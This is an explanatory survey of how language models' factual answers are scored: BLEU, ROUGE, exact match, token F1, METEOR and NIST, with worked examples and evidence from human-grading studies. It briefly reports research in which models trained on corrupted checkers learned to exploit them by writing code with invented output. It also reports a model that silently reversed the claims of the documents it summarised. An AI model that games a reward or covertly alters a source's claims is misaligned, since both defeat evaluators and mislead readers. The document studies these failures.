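# Scoring factual answers from language models: word overlap, semantic similarity and factuality measures

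## What does a score for a factual answer have to measure?

Automatic scoring of factual answers means using a program instead of a human reader to grade a language model's replies to factual questions. A language model is an AI system that produces text. In the usual test, someone compiles a set of questions and writes an accepted answer to each, called the *reference answer*. The model answers the same questions, and a scoring program, or *metric*, gives each reply, called the *candidate answer*, a number or a verdict of right or wrong. Some metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that the candidate and reference share. Others estimate how close the two are in meaning, check claims against evidence, or use a second language model to grade the reply.

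The answers at issue are knowledge-intensive. In *KILT*, a benchmark built on one snapshot of Wikipedia, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) used the term for tasks that need access to large external sources of knowledge, including open-domain question answering and fact checking. The value of such an answer lies in a few specifics, such as a name, a date, a quantity or a relation between two things. A birth date with two digits swapped is of no use to the reader, however well the sentence reads, whereas a clumsy translation is still of some use.

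Human readers are good at catching the swapped digits, but their time is expensive and human grading does not scale (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*). For *CUS-QA*, a test set about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), native speakers spent 106 hours rating the answers of a handful of models, and each further model would take more. Most researchers therefore automate the grading. Ilia and Aziz (2026, *A Tale of Two Error Categories*) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 of them (91%) used a program to judge correctness. Only 14 of those 61 had checked the program against human verdicts. The survey covers one research area, so the exact shares may differ in others.

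### Four answers about Marie Curie

One example is the question "When and where was Marie Curie born?", with the reference answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867." Four candidate answers show most of the ways an answer can be right or wrong.

| Name | Candidate answer | How it stands to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT | Warsaw, 7 November 1867 | Place and date both right |
| WRONG YEAR | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1876. | Place and day right, year wrong |
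| NEGATED | Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867. | Denies a true statement |
| ADDED CLAIM | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes. | Answers the question correctly, then adds a falsehood: she won two |

A human reader with the reference at hand can easily pass SHORT and fail WRONG YEAR and NEGATED. ADDED CLAIM is harder, because the verdict depends on the marking rule. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) rank eight classes of answer, and they place a correct answer with a false addition below an incomplete answer that contains nothing false. The raters for CUS-QA were more lenient. They could pass an answer as correct despite a minor invented detail, and they recorded separately whether the whole answer was true, whether it kept to what the question asked, and whether it was grammatical and in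 the right language. On Czech questions about Czechia, the best open model that Libovický and colleagues tested gave a correct answer 58.7% of the time but met all four criteria only 53.4% of the time.

### Similarity, consistency, accuracy and compliance

"Correct" is thus a loose word, and in work on scoring it can stand for any of four properties.

*Similarity to a reference* is closeness to the accepted answer, in wording or in meaning. *Factual consistency* is agreement with a given source text, such as an article the model had to summarise. *TRUE* (2022), a survey of methods for checking consistency, defines it strictly as requiring everything factual in the answer to agree with the source, whether or not the source is right. *Factual accuracy* is truth about the world. *Compliance* is doing what the request asked, which includes addressing the question, covering all its parts, and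 keeping to the required language and format.

Any two of these can come apart:

| Pair | A case |
|---|---|
| Similarity and accuracy | WRONG YEAR differs from the reference by two digits and is false. |
| Similarity and consistency | If the source misprints the year as 1876, an exact copy of the reference contradicts the source. |
| Similarity and compliance | An exact copy of the reference fails a request for the date alone, in the form 1867-11-07. |
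| Consistency and accuracy | With the same misprinted source, WRONG YEAR is consistent and false. |
| Consistency and compliance | "Marie Curie was born in the nineteenth century" agrees with any sound biography but gives neither the date nor the place. |
| Accuracy and compliance | SHORT is true but breaks an instruction to reply in a full sentence. |

Of the four, only similarity is measured purely as a stand-in for something else. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of fact-checking research, that an answer can score high for shared words or shared meaning and still contain false content. A correct answer may also look nothing like the reference. Yotkova and colleagues give the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, to which two perfect answers may have no city in common.

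Consistency and accuracy are easier to confuse, because an answer that agrees with a good source is usually also true. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had annotators label each sentence of an answer twice, once for agreement with the supporting documents and once for truth, and allowed for all four combinations. In their example, a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and a model concludes that Orwell wrote it that year, although he wrote it in 1948. On the strict definition this answer is also inconsistent with the document, which gives only a publication date, but a checker could easily miss the change from "published" to "written".

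Conversely, some answers are true because they depart from their source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents on a shared template. The central claim agreed with what models treat as true in one document of each pair and conflicted with it in the other. Models were asked to summarise the documents, so a faithful summary had to report the claim either way. With a plain request, every model tested was 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less faithful to the conflicting documents. One version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without disclosing the change in 46.9% of its summaries on unsafe or sensitive topics. Such a summary may be accurate, but it misinforms anyone who wants to know what the source claims.

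A model can also be good at answering from a supplied document and poor at recalling facts, or the reverse. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on long answers that had to be based on a supplied document and on short factual questions that had to be answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the first test and 57.1% on the second, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little. Difficulty is less likely to explain why the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests, and a single "factuality" score would hide that difference.

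Compliance with the request needs its own check because an answer can avoid factual errors by being vague. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in its third quarter, answered with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply doesn't contradict the financial report, but it doesn't answer the question either. The benchmark counts such replies as inaccurate, since otherwise a model could raise its score by saying less. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports an audit in which a checker was told to ignore truth and judge only whether an output followed its instructions.

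If a test does not score instruction-following separately from knowledge, a model that fails to follow an instruction can seem not to know the answer. Libovický and colleagues gave models relevant passages from the local Wikipedia, which improved results everywhere except on English questions about Ukraine, where Llama 3.3's score fell from 54.3% to 51.2%. The researchers read the outputs and found that this happened because the models often replied in Ukrainian despite an instruction to use the language of the question.

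### False rejection and false acceptance

A metric makes a *false rejection* when it marks a correct answer such as SHORT wrong, and a *false acceptance* when it passes an incorrect one such as WRONG YEAR. The two errors need to be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each occurs.

Jacovi and colleagues compared the verdicts of language models with human labels on 402 responses, most of which were accurate. With one prompt, GPT-4o matched the human label 83.7% of the time by accepting nearly every response, including 98.4% of the inaccurate ones. With a different prompt, its overall agreement fell to 80.5%, but it accepted only 32.3% of the inaccurate responses and rejected 17.2% of the accurate ones. The second prompt is far better for finding errors, even though its overall agreement is lower.

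False rejection can be just as common. *TinyV* (2025) examined a rule-based checker for mathematics and found that 38.5% of the responses it had marked wrong were correct, mostly because the matching rules failed when the response or the reference contained ordinary words. The false rejection rate can differ widely from this figure because it is the share of correct responses that are marked wrong.

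Which error does more harm depends on how the score is used. In a comparison of two models, false rejections distort the result if they affect one model more than the other, for example the one that gives terser answers. When the score serves as a reward in training, false acceptances are the greater danger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted checkers. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format only slowed learning, as the models stopped using that format and reached about the same final level. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward within about 50 training steps, and progress stalled below the normal level. When it accepted anything that contained the word "python", the models learned to write code with an invented output, and their true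 performance fell to almost nothing. Arithmetic is simpler than biography, but biographical answers can also be near misses, such as a year that is off by nine.

### How researchers test a metric

A metric must itself be tested against answers that people have labelled, and people sometimes disagree about the labels. Researchers usually give some answers to two people and report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when the raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For CUS-QA, kappa averaged 0.84 on correctness and 0.70 on relevance. Ilia and Aziz obtained 0.88 on trivia questions but 0.75 on ambiguous ones. When raters disagree this much, some of a metric's apparent error comes from the labels.

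The commonest comparison between metric and labels is a correlation coefficient. Write *x* for the metric's scores and *z* for the human scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the two lie on a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(z − z̄)²]

Here x̄ and z̄ are the averages. Kendall's coefficient uses only order. It takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that metric and humans put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

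τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients both run from −1 to 1. Right-or-wrong labels produce many ties, and a variant of Kendall's τ called τ-b corrects for them. Spearman's coefficient, also common, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks.

When a metric is tested against human ratings, how the scores are grouped matters more than which correlation coefficient is used. *System-level agreement* averages each model's scores over all questions, then checks whether the metric and the humans rank the models alike. *Answer-level agreement* compares scores on single answers. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways to measure answer-level agreement: pool all answers, correlate across models for each question and average, or correlate across questions for each model and average. Together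 with system-level agreement, that gives four groupings, and using each with three coefficients gives twelve possible tests. On a standard set of rated summaries, no two tests ranked the metrics identically, and the differences were larger between groupings than between coefficients.

System-level agreement is an easier test than answer-level agreement because errors cancel in an average. Suppose a metric never accepts a wrong answer but rejects one correct answer in five, whichever model wrote it. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 64 and a model that is right 60% of the time scores 48, so the metric ranks them correctly. But for every 100 answers from the better model, the metric rejects 36, of which 16 are correct.

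On the text questions in CUS-QA, ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences, correlated with human verdicts at 0.83 across models but only 0.48 across single answers. The two figures come from different coefficients, and a high rank correlation over so few models is weak evidence in any case. Oliva and colleagues report that BLEU and ROUGE were originally validated at system level, BLEU on translations and ROUGE on summaries, so neither validation establishes that the metric can distinguish an answer of 1867 from one of 1876.

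For verdicts on single answers, *TRUE* recommends AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true detections against the share of false alarms at every cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the metric does no better than chance. If ADDED CLAIM counts as wrong, the Curie example has one correct candidate, SHORT, and three incorrect ones, so a metric that scores SHORT above two of the three has an AUROC of 0.67.

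AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no verdict has to choose one. Ilia and Aziz found that this choice can determine whether a metric performs well. On one set of trivia answers, ROUGE-L was a middling measure of correctness with a cut-off of 0.3 but among the good ones with a cut-off of 0.1.

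## How do BLEU, ROUGE and exact match compute a score?

The common overlap scores were all designed for purposes other than testing free-form factual answers. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) introduced BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in *Bleu*, an IBM report on machine translation that was followed by a conference paper in 2002. Translators write one or more references for each test sentence, and a program can then compare the output of any number of translation systems with these references and give each system a single score for the whole test set. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries because even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the main annual test would have taken over 3,000 hours.

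Researchers soon applied the method to question answering. Soricut and Brill (2004) treated the translation and summary scores as one family of measures and used it to score answers too. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) presented a similar measure, POURPRE, in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. It counts the n-grams that an answer shares with a human-written key.

Exact match and token F1 became widely used through a reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text in the supplied passage. They chose this design partly because copied text is easier to score than free-form answers. That advantage is lost when a model writes its own sentences. Later benchmarks reused the scoring functions, including ReCoRD, whose scoring code on Hugging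 Face, a site for sharing models and data, is marked as coming from SQuAD. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, used F1 to chart progress on SQuAD, from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human level of 91.22 in September 2018.

### BLEU

BLEU is built on *precision*, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Repetition inflates plain precision. If a candidate consists of the word "Warsaw" ten times, all ten words occur in the Curie reference, and the precision is 10/10. BLEU therefore *clips* each n-gram's count at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "Warsaw" occurs there once, so the clipped precision is 1/10. For n-grams of length n:

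pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, largest count in any one reference) / Σ (count in candidate)

BLEU sums the counts over every sentence in the test set before dividing to get a precision. The standard version, BLEU-4, calculates one precision for single words and one each for runs of two, three and four words, then takes their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product.

Precision alone would favour fragments. Every n-gram in "was born in Warsaw" occurs in the reference, so all four precisions equal 1, although the date is missing. The usual remedy is *recall*, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. In a companion paper, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), explain why they avoided it: several references may translate one source word in different ways, and a good translation uses only one of them.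 They multiplied the mean by a *brevity penalty* instead:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here c is the total length of the candidates, and r is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length for each candidate sentence. "Was born in Warsaw" has four words and its reference has ten, so its penalty is e^(−1.5), or 0.22, and its score is also 0.22.

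Papineni and colleagues also varied the length of n-grams. On French and Spanish translations, single words best predicted human ratings of adequacy (how much of the content came across), while longer n-grams tracked fluency better. The longer n-grams in BLEU-4 therefore make it more sensitive to phrasing, which matters less in a factual answer than in a translation.

The geometric mean is a problem when scoring a single answer, because the whole score is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warn that BLEU can be meaningless for a single sentence. The problem rarely arises over a whole test set, where some four-word run nearly always matches. Programs that score single sentences often apply *smoothing*, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number.

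### ROUGE

ROUGE-N uses recall where BLEU uses precision:

ROUGE-N = (reference n-grams that the candidate matches) / (all n-grams in the reference)

The Curie reference has nine two-word runs. WRONG YEAR and NEGATED each match eight of them and score 0.89 on ROUGE-2, while SHORT matches two and scores 0.22. ADDED CLAIM matches all nine and scores 1.00, because recall does not penalize added words.

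ROUGE-L drops the fixed n-gram length. It uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words come between them. If the reference has m words and the candidate n, then:

R = LCS / m and P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and F is the *F1 score*, 2PR / (P + R). The summarisation evaluations that Lin worked with used a β so high that only recall mattered. With that setting, NEGATED and ADDED CLAIM would both score 1.00, because each contains the entire reference in order.

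The main advantage of ROUGE-L over a plain word count is that it accounts for word order. Lin compares two candidates with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares a three-word subsequence with the reference and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares a two-word subsequence and scores 0.50. ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score because the only word pair either shares with the reference is "the gunman".

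On single-document summaries from 2002, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both correlated with human scores at 0.99. This correlation was measured at the system level, across 14 systems. The human judges rated *coverage*, the share of a human summary's content that also appeared in the system's summary. Their ratings were not designed to penalise false additions, so the high correlation does not show that ROUGE can detect them.

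### Exact match and token F1

Both SQuAD scores begin by normalising the two texts. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces extra spaces. *Exact match* is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* treats each text as an unordered collection of words, or tokens, and counts the words they share, clipping repeats as BLEU does:

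P = shared words / words in candidate

R = shared words / words in reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several references, the script keeps the best score for each measure. It then averages over all questions.

Exact match depends on word order, but token F1 does not. The answer "November 7, 1867" fails exact match against the reference "7 November 1867" but has a token F1 of 1.00. Ignoring word order is appropriate for dates, but not for sentences about who did what to whom. For example, "the gunman killed police" also has a token F1 of 1.00 against the reference "police killed the gunman".

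Normalisation can cause scoring errors. Because the script deletes full stops and hyphens, "3.5" becomes "35" and "-5" becomes "5", so an answer with a misplaced decimal point or a missing minus sign can pass exact match. The date 1867-11-07 becomes the single word "18671107", which shares no words with "7 November 1867" and scores zero on both measures. The rules are also specific to English. According to the documentation of micm_nlp, a software package with its own version of token F1, scores in other languages are not comparable with published English figures because the program removes only English articles.

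Even careful human answers often fail exact match. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared people's answers to the same SQuAD questions, the answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. These people selected words from a passage, which leaves far less room for variation than composing a sentence.

### The Curie answers, scored

The reference, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867", has ten words. Ignoring case and punctuation, the counts for BLEU-4 are:

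| Candidate | 1-grams matched | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| WRONG YEAR | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| NEGATED | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| ADDED CLAIM | 10 of 15 | 9 of 14 | 8 of 13 | 7 of 12 | 1 | 0.63 |

SHORT scores zero because its only four-word sequence, "Warsaw 7 November 1867", lacks the "on" in the reference. Smoothing could not raise its score above 0.22, because the brevity penalty would apply even if all four precisions were perfect. The fragment "was born in Warsaw" scores 0.22 even though it leaves out half the answer.

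For ROUGE-L the counts are:

| Candidate | Words | LCS | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 4 | 4 | 4/10 | 4/4 | 0.57 |
| WRONG YEAR | 10 | 9 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| NEGATED | 11 | 10 | 10/10 | 10/11 | 0.95 |
| ADDED CLAIM | 15 | 10 | 10/10 | 10/15 | 0.80 |

Token F1 gives the same four numbers, because the shared words are in the same order as in the reference. Exact match gives zero to all four candidates.

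SHORT, the only fully correct answer, scores lowest on both BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. The AUROC is therefore 0 on both, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Any threshold low enough to accept SHORT also accepts all the incorrect answers. The four answers were hand-picked, so they illustrate the cause but can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice.

### Every word has the same weight

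Suppose a fifth candidate reads "Marie Curie is born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867." It uses the present tense, but every fact is right. Like WRONG YEAR, it differs from the reference in one word out of ten, so it also scores 0.90 on ROUGE-L and token F1. Both measures give "was" the same weight as the year, although only a wrong year makes the answer false.

BLEU-4 scores the harmless change well below the harmful one. The wrong year comes at the end of the sentence, so only one n-gram of each length fails to match. The word "is" comes third, so one single word, two pairs, three triples and three four-word sequences fail to match. The precisions fall to 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, giving a score of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the wrong year. BLEU's penalty for an error therefore depends partly on the error's position in the sentence.

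Weighting all words equally is a known weakness in translation scoring as well. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, point out that BLEU penalizes a missing content word no more than a missing function word such as "the". They compare two translations of a sentence about an Iranian minister's plan to boycott a conference. One was garbled and lost the boycott, yet it matched 27 single words and ten four-word runs. The other made clear that the minister would not attend, and matched 24 single words and 12 four-word runs. Despite the similar counts, the two judges gave the garbled version 3 and 2 on a five-point scale for adequacy, and the clear one 5 and 4.

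BLEU also puts few limits on word order beyond the word sequences it matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues took an 18-word translation with ten matching pairs of adjacent words and calculated that at least 40,320 rearrangements would score about the same. Some rearrangements of a factual answer would attach the right date to the wrong event.

### Stems and synonyms

METEOR was an early attempt to mend BLEU by matching words more generously. Banerjee and Lavie align the candidate with the reference in three passes. The first links identical words, the second links words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and the third links synonyms. From the matches they compute precision and recall, and combine them with most of the weight on recall:

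F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

They then group the matched words into *chunks*, stretches that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and reduce the score when there are many chunks:

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

SHORT has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so F is 0.43. Its four matched words form two chunks, "Warsaw" and "7 November 1867", which lowers the score to 0.40. WRONG YEAR gets 0.90, ADDED CLAIM 0.95 and NEGATED 0.99. SHORT, the correct answer, still scores lowest, and the emphasis on recall has put it further behind the others. Synonyms make no difference, because 1867 and 1876 have none and NEGATED is wrong because of an extra word.

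In translation, METEOR correlated better with human judgments than BLEU did, at 0.964 against 0.817 across a set of Chinese-to-English systems. On individual sentences, however, its correlation averaged only 0.331 for Chinese and 0.347 for Arabic. Looser matching can stop a scorer from wrongly rejecting "physician" when the reference has "doctor", but it doesn't help the scorer detect a false date.

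### Weights for rare words

If equal weights are the trouble, unequal ones are a natural repair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in Doddington's study *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002). The resulting score, also known as NIST, gives each matched n-gram an information weight based on how often it occurs in the references:

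Info(w₁…wₙ) = log₂ [count of w₁…wₙ₋₁ / count of w₁…wₙ]

For a single word, the numerator is the total number of words in the test set. In an invented test set of 1,000 ten-word sentences about births, "was" occurs 1,000 times and "1867" occurs once. The weight of "was" is log₂(10,000 / 1,000), or 3.3, and the weight of "1867" is log₂(10,000 / 1), or 13.3. A wrong year therefore loses about four times as much credit as a wrong "was".

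That is an improvement, but a word's rarity is only a rough guide to whether it answers the question. "Marie" and "Curie" could be just as rare as "1867", and WRONG YEAR gets full credit for repeating them, although the question already gave the name. The weights also apply only to n-grams that match. The score is the total weight of the matches divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate, so for single words, the "not" in NEGATED only increases the divisor by one, as any harmless extra word would. Most of SHORT's words are rare, which should raise its score, but NIST has its own brevity penalty, which halves the score when the candidate is two-thirds as long as the reference. SHORT has four words to the reference's ten, so the penalty multiplies its score by about 0.03.

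A cruder weighting deletes the most common words. Lin found that on one set of multi-document summaries, this raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 with human scores from 0.48 to 0.86. But many lists of words to delete include "not". If a program strips "was", "in", "on", "and" and "not" from the Curie texts, NEGATED becomes identical to the reference and its ROUGE-L F1 rises to 1.00. SHORT rises to 0.73 but remains last. Some versions of METEOR keep all the words and weight function words and content words separately, as Moravia describes in the help pages of its translation software. "Warsaw" and "1867" are both content words, so that scheme also can't give more weight to the one the candidate had to get right.

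The companion paper on BLEU also tested a score based only on names and other specifics. Human annotators mark the *named entities* in the reference, and a program searches for each one in the candidate. If the date counts as an entity, the Curie reference has three: the person, the city and the date. SHORT lacks the person and WRONG YEAR lacks the correct date, so each scores two out of three. NEGATED and ADDED CLAIM contain all three entities and get full scores. Strict matching is also a problem for foreign names. Papineni and colleagues report that even human translators agreed on only about 60% of the entities in texts translated from Arabic and Chinese.

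### More references

The simplest fix is to add more references. With "Warsaw, 7 November 1867" as a second accepted answer, SHORT scores 1.00 on exact match, token F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4. If the short reference replaced the long one instead, the correct full sentence would have a token F1 of 0.57, below the 0.75 of the incorrect "Warsaw, 7 November 1876".

Keeping both references avoids that, but someone must still anticipate each acceptable wording. The answer "She was born on November 7, 1867, in Warsaw" is correct, yet its best token F1 against the two references is 0.84 and its best ROUGE-L is 0.53. WRONG YEAR still scores 0.90 on both measures. Extra references raise the scores of correct answers that resemble them, but they never lower the score of a wrong answer.

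Using several references can raise the BLEU score of a wrong answer, because BLEU may count matching n-grams from different references. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 in the calendar then used in England, and on 4 January 1643 in the modern one, so a test set might accept both dates. The candidate "25 December 1643" is wrong in either calendar, but each of its three words occurs in one of the references, so its single-word precision is 1. Token F1 and ROUGE-L compare the candidate with one reference at a time, and give it at most 0.67, for the two words it shares with the first date.

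Early tests found little benefit from extra references. In the NIST study, using more than one did not significantly improve correlation with human judgments. Lin found that using three references instead of one raised the correlation of ROUGE-2 from 0.84 to 0.87 on one set of summaries, but brought no gain on a larger set of very short ones. Both compared whole systems. The NIST study suggests that references mattered little there because changing them moved every system's score by a similar amount, which left the ranking largely intact. A single answer's score can still change a lot, as SHORT's did when it rose from 0.57 to 1.00.

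## Why do overlap scores misjudge short factual answers?

The Curie candidates show how overlap scores can misjudge an answer, but not how often this happens with answers from real systems. Measuring that requires people to grade the answers independently of the metric. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale for the reading test SQuAD in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*.

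In this study, raters compared candidate answers that had failed exact match with reference answers. For each pair, a rater saw the question, the Wikipedia passage and both answers, and first decided whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, the rater decided whether it would give the person asking at least the same information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. A candidate that passed both checks counted as *equivalent*. The study collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs, and two raters who saw the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

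Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, although exact match gives all of them zero. The better a system is, the more likely it is that a failed match is a correct answer in different words. Raters accepted 40% of the answers that matched no reference from BiDAF, a model from 2016, compared with 66% and 67% from the stronger models XLNet and Luke.

Token F1 helps somewhat by giving partial credit. Classifying answers with a cut-off of 0.5 matched the raters' judgements on 76% of the test pairs, and a cut-off fitted to the training ratings raised this to 83%. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Bulian and colleagues found a similar ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers across the non-zero scores, so an F1 of 0.6 does not mean an answer is twice as correct as one with an F1 of 0.3.

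### Right answers with low scores and wrong answers with high ones

The study's own examples show where the errors come from. The questions here are shortened.

| Question | Reference | Candidate | Token F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| Who did Tesla think would run the world? | women | Queen Bees | 0 | Yes |
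| Why is Warsaw's flora so rich in species? | location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.14 | Yes |
| Besides sun, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| How do people think NP and co-NP are related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |

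The sea-level answer scores zero because the program compares strings and does not convert units. The two ranges are equal but share no words. Approximate figures, percentages compared with absolute numbers, and numbers written as words cause the same problem. "Napoleon" gets no credit because of a possessive ending, which normalisation does not remove.

In the last row, P, NP and co-NP are classes of computational problems, and the candidate makes a claim about the wrong pair of classes. The two six-word sentences share five words, so F1 is 5/6, or 0.83 (Bulian and colleagues print 0.84). "NP" counts as a shared word even though it is on opposite sides in the two statements. As with a wrong year, a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly.

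In the rows about rain and teachers, the candidate drops one word from the reference. Dropping "infrequent" reverses the meaning of the answer, while dropping "teachers" loses nothing because the question already asked about teachers. F1 is higher for the harmless omission, but only because that reference has three words and the other has two. If the question had asked about types of school, "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" would no longer be equivalent, but F1 would still be 0.80 because its calculation doesn't use the question.

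Occasionally, whether an answer is acceptable also depends on the passage. For example, "Queen Bees" is acceptable only because Tesla used it as a metaphor for women. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random answer pairs and found that only 2–3% needed a closer look at the passage.

### Equivalence has a direction

The Warsaw example also shows why no symmetric score, which stays the same when the candidate and reference are swapped, can reproduce the raters' verdicts. The long candidate contains everything in the reference "location" and adds a useful explanation. If the long phrase were the reference and "location" the candidate, the candidate would leave out most of the answer, and a rater could reasonably reject it.

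Token F1 stays the same when the candidate and reference are swapped. If the texts share S words and have lengths c and r, F1 simplifies to 2S / (c + r), which is symmetric in c and r. Bulian and colleagues define a good candidate asymmetrically, as one with at least the relevant information in the reference and nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. They also trained a classifier called BEM on the ratings. It agreed with raters on 89.7% of the test pairs, compared with 84.6% for a symmetric version.

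Recall alone is asymmetric, but it ignores added words, so it gives full marks to both NEGATED and the long Warsaw answer. To separate the two, a score would have to account for the meaning of the extra words.

Raters might also accept added details less often in a modern language model's answers than they did in the SQuAD answers. Every SQuAD candidate was a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage, so any added detail was usually true. A model that writes its own answers can add a false middle name or date. Bulian and colleagues noticed in a small experiment that BEM generally accepts such details.

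### Twelve systems graded by hand

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, examined answers that models had written freely. They put 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real search queries, to 12 systems. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia and gave short answers. In the other two, OpenAI's InstructGPT answered from memory. The *zero-shot* version was given no worked examples, and the *few-shot* version was first given 64 questions with their answers.

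Two annotators graded the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them. They could use a search engine, and a third annotator settled the 202 disagreements. The results for four of the systems, in percent, were:

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
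| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The two InstructGPT versions had the lowest exact-match scores of the 12 systems, but human judgement placed the few-shot version first and the zero-shot version in a tie for fourth. The few-shot version had nearly three times the exact-match score of the zero-shot version but was only 4.4 points more accurate. This is probably because the 64 examples showed the model how short an answer should be.

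Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half meant the same as the reference but were worded differently, and some of these contained the reference verbatim inside a longer explanation. Another 20.6% answered questions that call for a list or have many possible answers. A further 15.0% were either more precise or less precise than the reference, as when one gives "1960" and the other "July 4, 1960" for the date the US flag gained its fiftieth star. The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references, which a better way of comparing texts would do little to fix. For example, the benchmark gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the correct answer is "Mestizos".

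Kendall's τ between each grader's ranking of the 12 systems and the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for F1, 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT. BEM and InstructGPT agreed with the human ranking much more closely than the overlap scores did, but they made a different mistake.

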